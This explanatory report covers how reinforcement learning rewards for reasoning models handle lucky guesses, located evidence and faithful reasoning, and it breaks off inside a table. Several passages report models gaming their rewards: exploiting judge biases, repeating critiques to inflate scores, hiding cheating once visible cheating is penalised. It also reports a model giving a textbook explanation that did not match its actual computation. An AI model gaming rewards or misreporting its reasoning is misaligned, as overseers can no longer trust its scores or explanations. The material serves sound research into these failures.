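# Rewarding correct answers, located evidence and faithful reasoning: do the extra rewards stop models guessing?

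## How a correct answer can earn full reward for bad reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, coding and other fields with checkable results, the score usually depends only on the final answer. This answer reward takes little computation, but a lucky guess earns as much as a careful derivation. Some researchers therefore add other terms to the reward. A localisation term rewards the model for pointing to the right place, such as a region of an image or a passage of text, and a faithfulness term rewards some quality of the written reasoning. Researchers disagree on whether these additions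 stop models from guessing or only make the reasoning read better.

### Training on the answer alone

The most common training method in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the precursor's training. In each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 complete responses, or rollouts, to each. A rule-based checker rewarded correct answers, comparing mathematical results with known ones and running code against test cases. The model received a second reward, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

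GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with the others for the same question. If rollout i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) writes σ out as the square root of the average squared distance from μ, and adds a small constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.

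For each token (a word or part of a word), the trainer divides its probability under the current model by its probability under the version that wrote the rollout. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the model to increase the result. This makes the rollout's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping removes the gain from pushing the ratio outside a set band around 1, and a separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

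Suppose a model is asked how many cups are in a photograph of three red cups and two blue ones, and it writes four rollouts. The first counts three red and two blue cups, adds them and answers five. The second states that cups often come in fives and answers five. The third counts both colours correctly but adds three and two incorrectly and answers six. The fourth guesses four. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 from it, so σ is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The second rollout's guess gets the same advantage as the first rollout's careful count. The third rollout gets the same penalty as the fourth's guess, even though its only mistake was in the addition. Changing the reward for wrong answers from 0 to −1 would leave these advantages the same, because the formula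 subtracts the average and divides by σ.

A lucky guess also gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other rollouts are correct. Had the second rollout been the only correct one, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of the others about −0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so an invalid step in a solution that reaches the correct answer becomes more likely along with the valid steps.

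How much this matters depends on how often guesses succeed. A model that picks at random among four options has about a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 rollouts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the American AIME mathematics competition, the chance is about 1.6%. Over many questions, random guessing among four options is right only 25% of the time, so training will favor a derivation that succeeds 80% of the time, even if it rewards only the answer. Such a reward permanently fails to favor the derivation over a shortcut only when the shortcut is as reliable.

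*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) formalizes this problem. If the training reward is the same for every path to the correct answer, a model can retrieve or guess the answer, write a justification afterwards and still be optimal under that reward. Xu proves that such a policy is suboptimal under a fuller reward that also scores the process, provided that the model sometimes reaches a point where another action would have earned the same answer reward and more process reward. The result applies most directly to retrieval, because guessing that often fails is not optimal even under the answer reward.

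### Flawed correct answers

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a flawed positive as a solution whose predicted answer matches the reference answer but which contains at least one logically invalid step. Other researchers call these solutions false positives, and this report calls them flawed correct answers. They made up 20% to 40% of correct rollouts in three models that Ding and colleagues examined before further training. The definition covers several kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

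Guessing is the simplest way for a model to earn full reward without good reasoning. The model has no adequate grounds for its answer but happens to be right, which is likely only when there are few possible answers. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones removes most of these cases.

A model that met a problem in its earlier training may remember the answer without being able to derive it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies miracle steps, which are abrupt jumps to the correct result with no valid derivation before them. The researchers made a small mathematics model answer immediately, without reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's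 written solutions had contained miracle steps, against 63% for problems where they had other kinds of flaw. Having the correct answer somewhere among 64 candidates is a weak form of knowledge, and Mang and colleagues infer memorisation by elimination, arguing that the problems were too hard, and the possible answers too varied, for easy solutions or luck to explain the result. Still, the gap between 83% and 63% suggests that miracle steps occur where the model has some access to the answer without deriving it.

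Some errors don't change the final answer. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, a model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x. In another, it reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The formal definition doesn't distinguish between these solutions, although the first could be sound apart from one wrong sign and the second uses a method that would fail on almost any other fraction.

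Finally, the reasoning can contradict the answer. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) show a model that concludes "lamp" in its reasoning about an image, then answers "box", which is correct. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate a milder contradiction, between steps of a solution. A model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the correct value is 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without comment. The written steps lead to the wrong result, so the model must have obtained the right one in a way it did not write down.

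### Four meanings of faithfulness

Extra reward terms meant to address these failures are usually called faithfulness terms, and researchers use "faithfulness" for at least four properties. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, says that there is no consensus definition.

The first property is soundness, which means that every step is logically valid. *FACT-E* (2026) uses a term close to this, "intra-chain faithfulness", for the logical dependencies between steps and the correctness of their content. The second is grounding, which means that the claims in the reasoning are true of the image, text or data supplied. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), this is the older meaning of "faithfulness" in research on text generation, while for reasoning models the term now usually refers to whether the explanation reflects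 the process behind the prediction. The third is consistency, which means that the reasoning leads to the answer the model then gives. The fourth is causal use, which means that the answer depends on the written reasoning and would change if someone cut or altered it.

A response to the photograph of the cups can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the model writes that there are four red cups and one blue cup, that four and one make five, and that the answer is five. The response is sound and consistent because the addition is valid and leads to the answer. It is not grounded, because the photograph shows three red cups and two blue ones. It is also not a flawed correct answer in Ding and colleagues' strict sense, because the error is a false observation, not an invalid inference. We cannot tell from the text whether the reasoning has causal use. A researcher would have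 to change the reasoning, for instance to four red cups and three blue ones, and let the model continue from there. If the model still answered five, the written count did not produce the answer.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same distinction between observing a chain of reasoning and intervening on it. A model whose steps all match the correct solution may still have written them as an explanation after the fact, and comparing texts cannot rule this out. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also distinguishes reasoning that justifies a predetermined answer from reasoning with gaps or contradictions. Readers can often spot gaps or contradictions in the text, but they may find no sign there that the answer was predetermined.

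Barez and colleagues want the chain both to influence the answer and to be complete. A complete chain discloses every critical factor behind the answer, but need not describe every internal computation. They treat soundness as partly separate, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. A reward for soundness would penalize the model even though its report was accurate.

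A combined score can hide which kind of failure occurred. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions from retrieved documents. Their reward includes a faithfulness term that averages four yes-or-no checks: whether the reasoning follows the model's stated plan, whether it cites only the documents the model selected, whether it supports the answer, and whether the cited documents support its claims. A response that invents a fact and one that departs from its plan can both score 0.75 by failing one check each. None of the checks tests whether the model actually used the stated reasoning to reach its answer.

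### A reward with three terms

In its general form, a reward that pays for all three things is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × answer + w₂ × localisation + w₃ × faithfulness

Shen, Tian and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reward in *CogniRoute*, a system for answering questions about social situations in videos. They reward correct answers, reasoning that attributes the answer to the right visual or audio evidence, and attention to the right moment in the clip. Many designs also add a small reward for following the required format.

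A simple program usually computes the answer term. Liu and colleagues ignore capitalization, punctuation and articles, but otherwise require an exact match with an accepted answer. *RSAT* (2026), a method for questions about tables, gives partial credit for overlapping words. When correct answers can take many forms, a language model may check whether the response matches the reference.

The localisation term needs annotations that mark where the evidence is. For images, *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) compares the model's boxes with boxes that people drew, using the area of overlap divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. Half of the score measures whether the model found every annotated region, and half measures whether each of its boxes matches one, since otherwise a model could gain by scattering boxes across the picture. Liu and colleagues give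 a reward of 1 for citing exactly the annotated supporting documents, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The *CogniRoute* term is unusual because it uses the model's attention weights, internal numbers that govern how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, rather than what the model writes. It compares how these weights are spread over time with the annotated moments.

Most designs compute the faithfulness term with a judge model, a language model that scores another model's reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues use one judge for consistency, which is given only the reasoning and the answer, and another for grounding. The grounding judge is also given the image, and it marks each visual claim as correct or incorrect. *RSAT* uses a smaller model to estimate the probability that the cited table cells imply each step. Another option is a process reward model, which scores intermediate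 steps, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final result (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). With step scores, tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tested, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and the steps after it.

The table applies a three-term reward to the four rollouts about the cups, with invented weights of 1 for the answer, 0.5 for location and 0.5 for grounding. As in *CogniRoute*, the faithfulness term counts only when the answer is correct, so the third rollout gets nothing for its accurate description.

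| Rollout | Answer | Location | Grounding | Reward | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly, answers five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +1.52 |
| Guesses five | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +0.17 |
| Counts correctly, adds wrongly, answers six | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.51 |
| Guesses four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.18 |

The extra terms break the tie, but the lucky guess still has a positive advantage, so it becomes more likely. Its advantage turns negative once good rollouts are common enough. If the fourth rollout had been another careful count, the guess would have had an advantage of +0.58 under the answer reward and −0.58 under the three-term reward. The three-term reward can therefore encourage guessing on questions the model finds hard while discouraging it on questions the model can already solve. The weights determine how common good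 rollouts must be before guessing is discouraged.

Every added reward term is also a new target for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Kancheti and colleagues therefore count consistency and sentence-level grounding only for correct answers, since a model could otherwise earn both rewards with wrong answers that were coherent and well described. Pan and colleagues list known biases in feedback from AI judges, including a preference for their own output and sensitivity to the order of the options. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse checkers that sometimes accept wrong responses, and derive conditions under which the reward rises during training while correctness falls. Developers generally cannot detect the accepted errors from what they observe during such training, so Moya and colleagues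 propose separate audits of correctness.

### Three positions

One position is that rewarding correct answers is enough. Guo and colleagues left the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using learned reward models, including those that score steps, for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training. On this view, unreliable shortcuts earn less reward over many questions, and an imperfect judge could do more harm than the flaws it was meant to remove. This approach requires answers that a program can check, which Guo and colleagues accept are not available for tasks such as writing.

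Others hold that extra terms are necessary and that they work. Ding and colleagues found that the share of flawed reasoning among correct answers stayed near 30% during training while accuracy rose, which is evidence against the idea that better answers bring better reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the task score alone improved its answers but lowered its grounding score from 67.7 to 63.6, and a second judge recorded a similar fall. Adding a process reward model improved both answers and grounding. Xu's theory gives a reason to expect such gains, because when two actions are equally good under the existing reward, an arbitrarily small extra reward can make one of them strictly better. But this result concerns optimal policies, and the cups example shows that in an actual group of rollouts, a guess may still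 score well above the average despite a small bonus.

Sceptics argue that extra reward terms mostly change what the model writes. Barez and colleagues argue that written chains of reasoning often diverge from the computation that produces the answer. They cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the American company Anthropic, which added 36 and 59 partly by using internal features that resemble a lookup table. When asked how it got the result, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school. A judge reading this description would find it sound, consistent with the answer and true of the numbers supplied, and would give it full marks. Xu adds that penalising visible cheating can lead a model to cheat in ways that are better hidden. If the sceptics are right, we should expect higher scores for soundness, grounding or consistency whether or not the model has stopped guessing,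 and only a test of whether the written reasoning causally affects the answer could distinguish the two cases.

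## The case for rewarding only the answer

Advocates of rewarding only the answer accept that this sometimes rewards bad reasoning. They argue that if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, it earns more reward on average over many rollouts, so training makes it more common even though nobody checks it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim for GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and test it on mathematics and code.

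### Why sound reasoning earns more on average

Suppose a model attempts one question many times. A share p of its rollouts is sound. A sound rollout reaches the right answer with probability a, and an unsound one does so with probability b. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

μ = pa + (1 − p)b

A sound rollout earns a on average, so its expected advantage in a large group is (a − μ)/σ. An unsound rollout's is (b − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

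sound: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

unsound: −p(a − b)/σ

Because every reward is 0 or 1, σ is the square root of μ(1 − μ). The signs of the expected advantages depend only on whether a exceeds b. If it does, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage, however rare it is. Wen and colleagues call the condition that a exceeds b the "Logic Prior" and expect it to hold because models learn much knowledge and logic before reinforcement learning starts. Their proof also requires a group that contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for the averages to be stable.

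The size of the advantage depends on how often unsound reasoning leads to a correct answer. The table is for a model whose reasoning is sound in 20% of rollouts (p = 0.2) and whose answers are correct in 90% of those sound rollouts (a = 0.9).

| How unsound rollouts reach an answer | b | Expected advantage, sound | Expected advantage, unsound | Sound share of correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
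| Guess a whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | +1.87 | −0.47 | 99.6% |
| Guess among four options | 0.25 | +1.07 | −0.27 | 47% |
| Guess between two options | 0.5 | +0.65 | −0.16 | 31% |
| Use a shortcut that works 80% of the time | 0.8 | +0.21 | −0.05 | 22% |
| Use a shortcut that works 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

With four options, sound reasoning has an expected advantage of about 1.07. With a shortcut that works 80% of the time, the advantage falls to about 0.21, which is small compared with the random variation in a single group. Among 16 rollouts, about three would be sound. If one of them gets the answer wrong, which happens about 27% of the time, the sound rollouts are only two-thirds correct and do worse than the shortcut. Training can still favor sound reasoning over thousands of such groups, but slowly. Answer-only training therefore drives out guessing where guesses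 often fail but has little effect where they usually succeed.

Wen and colleagues expect the process to accelerate. As the model reasons better across many questions, a should rise and b should fall, widening the gap between them. In the ideal case, where sound reasoning always reaches the right answer and unsound reasoning never does, the expected advantage of sound reasoning is the square root of (1 − p)/p. This equals 2 when a fifth of rollouts are sound and falls towards zero as that share approaches one.

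### Counting an answer only when the reasoning is sound

The experiments respond to a finding that cast doubt on this kind of training. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after training on checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as K grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Yue and colleagues proposed that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training only helps it find them in fewer attempts.

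Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K counts lucky guesses, which pile up as attempts increase. Someone who guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. If a model writes G rollouts and D of them meet both conditions, then

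CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

The fraction is the chance that K rollouts drawn from the G contain no success. Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula but counts every correct answer as a success. If 4 of 16 rollouts have the right answer and only one of those has sound reasoning, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with a variant of GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The judge, a much smaller model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked for calculation, logical and conceptual errors. It also checked for missing steps, so its standard was somewhat stricter than soundness alone. It checked every solution three times, and Wen and colleagues computed results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two or all three checks. They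 also read some of the solutions, mainly for problems where the model occasionally got the right answer but never with reasoning that the judge accepted. In one such problem, about a rhombus on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

On the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained one under Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized them. The gap was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already solve most problems within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes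 many physics problems and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

These results depend on the judge. Checking each solution three times reduces random errors. If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of flawed solutions and its errors are independent, it would accept only 0.8% of them all three times. But the same model with the same instructions is likely to miss the same mistake each time. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the trained model may instead have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. Sceptics of faithfulness rewards raise the same worry about models trained to satisfy a judge, although here the judge took no part in the training.

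A second experiment relies less on the judge. Wen and colleagues took solutions to the training problems from the base model, from two stages of a training run and from the finished model, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on each set. The copies trained on solutions from later stages scored higher, and the one trained on the finished model's solutions nearly matched that model on single attempts at new AIME problems. Even the solutions that the judge had marked as flawed became better training data as the run went on. A solution with one bad step can evidently contain a lot of useful reasoning, which would be lost if the reward rejected the whole solution. However, the scores measured only whether answers were right, so the experiment can't establish that the reasoning was sound.

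A model can rarely pass a programming problem by guessing, because the checker runs its code, so Wen and colleagues used ordinary Pass@K for programming. They compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its starting model before reinforcement learning. AceReason-Nemotron-7B did better on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, including at large K. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also kept its lead on the one version they tested it on, and its lead at large K came entirely from medium and hard problems. The mathematics version of Skywork-OR1 had no clear lead at large K, even under CoT-Pass@K. Its starting model had already learned from the solutions of a stronger reasoning model, and Wen and colleagues suspect it had little left to learn from answer rewards in mathematics.

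### How the number of possible answers matters

If guessing survives where guesses often succeed, correct answers with flawed reasoning should be common in tasks with few possible answers and rare in tasks with many. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares one task of each kind. The task with many possible answers is MATH-500. In the other, a model critiques two responses from HelpSteer3, a collection of paired responses with human preferences, and then chooses the better one. A model that does this is called a generative reward model, and developers use its choices to train other models.

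In the preference task, a flawed critique accompanied 44.24% of the correct choices made by RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B (a model trained for such judgements), 33.62% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues describe the probability of a mismatch between answer and reasoning as "extremely low across all models". They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since invalid reasoning seldom produces the right one when there are many.

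Their figures also allow a rough estimate of b. Wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. Assuming they always did, the three models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 (65%, 80% and 82%, in the same order) implies that a flawed critique still led to the right choice about 45%, 58% and 54% of the time. So in this task, a model that misjudges the responses does about as well as random choice (50%), as the simple guessing model predicts.

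The comparison with mathematics is imperfect. Mismatches are also rare when nearly all the reasoning is sound, and MATH-500 is fairly easy for current models. Wen and colleagues found many more correct answers with flawed reasoning on harder problems, even though those problems also had whole-number answers. The standards differed too, because Gemini 2.5 Pro compared mathematical solutions with a reference solution but scored critiques by their similarity to human reviewers' critiques. A true critique that focused on minor points could therefore count as flawed. Gemini's own lower rate may also partly reflect a preference for its own output, since it was both the judge and one of the models tested.

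Adding options does not remove every shortcut. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the success rate of flawed reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic preference for the correct option. With n options, a weight λ on guessing and a preference s, this gives

b = λ/n + (1 − λ)s

Suppose the model guesses at random half the time and otherwise picks the correct option 70% of the time because the wrong ones look implausible. Then b is 0.475 with four options and 0.40 with ten. In this case, making the wrong options more plausible would lower b more than adding options would.

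Developers who train on mathematics usually remove multiple-choice questions or turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions, according to Wang and colleagues. Neither is possible when the task is to choose between two responses. For that task, adding a reward for critiques that resembled human ones improved Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on all seven benchmarks they used. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 71.3% to 73.8%.

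### Cheap checks and fewer ways to cheat

Answer rewards are also faster to compute. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained, computing the answer reward took 2 seconds per training step, while comparing critiques with human ones took 113 seconds. With an additional model that predicted critique quality where no human critique existed, a full step took 289 seconds instead of 156. Running some of the work in parallel cut this to 196 seconds, so the extra reward made each step about 26% longer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the increase was 17%. The time saved would hardly be enough reason to reward only the answer if the extra reward worked well. But the extra reward also requires human critiques, which Wang and colleagues consider too expensive to collect for large datasets.

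A stronger reason to reward only the answer is that models can be unreliable judges of reasoning. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and asked other models whether each was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human label 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 92% and 86% when the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, but this requires a human critique for every item. Without human critiques, a developer who also rewards reasoning may add a good deal of error to a reward that was nearly exact.

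A model can also learn to exploit some of those errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, distinguishes random ones, which a model can't learn to trigger, from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. In Wang and colleagues' early experiments, a reward for covering the points in the human critique led the model to write far too many criticisms. A reward that also penalized irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating the same critiques. Its critique reward rose while its answer reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition.

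Answer checkers can also make systematic errors, but a model has less to exploit when a checker compares two numbers than when a judge reads several pages of reasoning. This advantage applies only when the goal is correct answers. If the goal is valid reasoning, *Checking the Checkers* notes, the checker makes an error every time it accepts a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning, and a model can learn to produce more of these answers.

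### Flawed solutions that training keeps

The theorem concerns the average advantage of sound rollouts and of unsound ones. An unsound rollout that reaches the right answer still gets the same advantage as a sound one, +1.28 in the four-option example. Unsound rollouts average a negative advantage only because three quarters of them reach a wrong answer, and each of those gets −0.78.

This limits what answer rewards can achieve on a single question. Suppose a model learned each question in isolation, and every update raised the probability of all correct rollouts by the same factor. Wrong answers would disappear, but the ratio of sound to flawed reasoning among the correct ones would not change. In the four-option example, rollouts with sound reasoning would rise from 20% of the total to 47% and stop there. The last column of the table gives this ceiling for each case. It is almost 100% with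 a thousand possible answers, but only 22% with a shortcut that works 80% of the time, which is barely higher than at the start.

To get past the ceiling, a model must apply what it learns from other questions, where the same bad habit gives a wrong answer. There is evidence that this happens. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps, on both easy and hard training questions. Selection within each question would not produce this rise by itself. Success on new problems also improved, and the gain under the stricter measure was visible within 20 steps.

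But the improvement was slow and incomplete. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of its correct answers. Ding and colleagues similarly saw correct answers with flawed reasoning persist at about 30% during training. Wen and colleagues conclude that answer rewards alone may be unable to correct the remaining flaws, because a question produces no advantage once every rollout gets it right. They add that their theorem explains how training changes reasoning on the training questions but does not guarantee that the change carries over to other questions.

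The premise that a exceeds b can also fail. A base model may rely on a false assumption that happens to give the right answers on the training questions, and GRPO will then strengthen this shortcut. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues suggested that human feedback or learning from another model's solutions might be essential in such cases. If the shortcut is exactly as accurate as sound reasoning, the expected advantages are zero, the tie that Xu analysed. If the shortcut is more accurate, the signs reverse and training drives out sound reasoning. This is quite possible on hard problems, because a model may reason validly for several pages and then run out of space or make a mistake in the final calculation.

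A large answer space doesn't protect against memorized answers either. If a model remembers the answer, b is close to 1 whether there are two possible answers or a thousand. The derivation also doesn't cover causal use, which training on the answer alone lowers in some tasks. Xu argues that correct answers would not be enough even where they are reliable, because people read and use the reasoning that a language model writes. The quality of that reasoning therefore matters in its own right, whereas the path to a win in Go or chess matters little.

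## Rewarding a judge for finding the faulty step

To stop rewarding correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, developers need a way to recognise them, and most use a judge model. But a judge that only chooses between "sound" and "flawed" can be right by guessing, and if its training rewards only the verdict, it is rewarded for lucky guesses just as the reasoning model was. In *FAPO* (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization), Ding and colleagues also reward the judge for naming the step where a solution first goes wrong, and then use the finished judge to train a reasoning model.

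### The location term

The judge reads a problem, its reference answer and a solution divided into numbered steps. Every solution in its training set has the correct final answer, so the answer doesn't give the verdict away. The judge replies with the number of the first faulty step, or with −1 if it finds no fault. A right verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If the judge correctly calls a solution flawed, it also loses

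|predicted step − true step| / n

where n is the number of steps.

The judge has to find the faulty step even when the final answer is correct, as in one solution that Ding and colleagues analysed by hand. In the problem, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite non-empty set whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the question asks for the sum of the elements of A. Each element a accounts for 2^(a−1) sets, so A is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} and the sum is 55. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrongly subtracted one from each count. It then tried {1}, {1, 2} and so on, never reached 2,024, and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which also add up to 55.

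The model wrote this solution in four parts, and the first error is in the second. If each part counts as a step, a judge that names step 2 earns 1. Step 4 also contains a real fault, because the model settles on a set that it has just shown not to fit, but a judge that names step 4 loses 2/4 and earns 0.5. A judge that calls the solution sound earns −1.

### Which guesses still pay

Suppose every solution has ten steps, half of the solutions are flawed, and the first error in a flawed solution is equally likely to be at any step. A randomly chosen step is 3.3 steps from the first error on average, so a judge that names a random step in a flawed solution loses an average of 0.33. The table compares several strategies.

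| Strategy | Reward on a flawed solution | Reward on a sound one | Average with location term | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "flawed", name a random step | +0.67 | −1 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Always say "flawed", name step 5 | +0.75 | −1 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Always say "sound" | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the right verdict, name a random step | +0.67 | +1 | +0.83 | +1 |
| Give the right verdict and the right step | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

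Without the location term, a judge that always says "flawed" earns the same reward as one that always says "sound". Adding the term makes always saying "flawed" a losing strategy, but always saying "sound" earns as much as before. A sound solution has no faulty step to name, so a judge that calls it sound gets the same reward whether it checked every line or none.

The location term therefore favours answering "sound" when the judge is uncertain. If the judge can't locate an error, it should say "flawed" only when it thinks the chance of an error is above about 55%, compared with 50% without the term. The mix of training examples matters more. If only 30% of solutions were flawed, always saying "sound" would earn an average reward of +0.4. If 60% were flawed, it would average −0.2, and always saying "flawed" would average 0 even with the location term. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding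 either habit has to balance the examples as well as add the term.

Both habits still earn far less reward than accurate judging, so a judge that can tell sound solutions from flawed ones has an incentive to do so. Advocates of answer-only rewards make the same argument about reasoning. It has the same weakness here, because it barely applies to a judge that can't yet tell sound and flawed solutions apart.

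The comparison within a GRPO group also protects some of the judge's guesses, as it did the lucky guess about the cups. Suppose a judge assesses a ten-step solution four times, and the first error is at step 4. One rollout names step 4, one guesses step 9 and two call the solution sound. Their rewards are 1, 0.5, −1 and −1, which gives the guess an advantage of +0.70. If the other three rollouts had all named step 4, its advantage would have been −1.73. Ding and colleagues see this as a benefit of the design. A judge can gain two points by correcting its verdict but at most one by improving the location, so training concentrates on verdicts first and on locations once the verdicts are mostly right.

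### How accurate the judge became

Ding and colleagues needed solutions with labelled errors. They had Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer about 17,000 mathematics problems, and kept the responses with correct answers. Qwen3-32B then looked for the first error in each response three times. The researchers discarded every response on which the three results differed, and trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on the remaining 85,000 or so. This filtering removes inconsistent labels but keeps any mistake that Qwen3-32B makes all three times.

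FlawedPositiveBench tests judges on solutions that reach the correct answer, taken from ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark with labelled errors. Precision is the share of the solutions a judge flags that are flawed, recall is the share of flawed solutions that it catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last column gives the judges' scores on ProcessBench, which also includes wrong answers and tests whether a judge finds the exact faulty step.

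| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (before training) | 69.4 | 97.9 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (a process reward model) | 74.3 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (source of the labels) | 85.1 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B (after training) | 87.5 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 83.3 |

Before training, the small judge came close to always answering "flawed". It caught nearly every flawed solution, but three in ten of its "flawed" verdicts were wrong, often because it treated trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors. Training cut that share to one in eight and made the judge slightly better than the model that had supplied its labels, but it also raised the share of flawed solutions that the judge missed from 2% to 9%. The reward pushes the judge in this direction, although most ways of making an over-critical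 judge less critical would lower recall somewhat.

The comparison reflects all of the training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the location term. It also uses a fixed set of solutions. As a reasoning model improves and fewer of its correct answers contain faulty steps, a larger share of the solutions the judge flags will be sound, because there will be more sound solutions to flag by mistake.

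### Using the judge to train a reasoner

When Ding and colleagues train the reasoning model, a wrong answer earns −1 and a correct answer earns 1. If the judge finds a flaw in a correct answer, they subtract a penalty λ, set to 1 by default, so the answer earns 0. Whether training encourages or discourages that flawed answer depends on the other rollouts in its group. The table shows two groups of eight rollouts, one from early in training and one from later.

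| Rollout | Reward | Early group (1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong): answer only | Early group: with penalty | Later group (5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong): answer only | Later group: with penalty |
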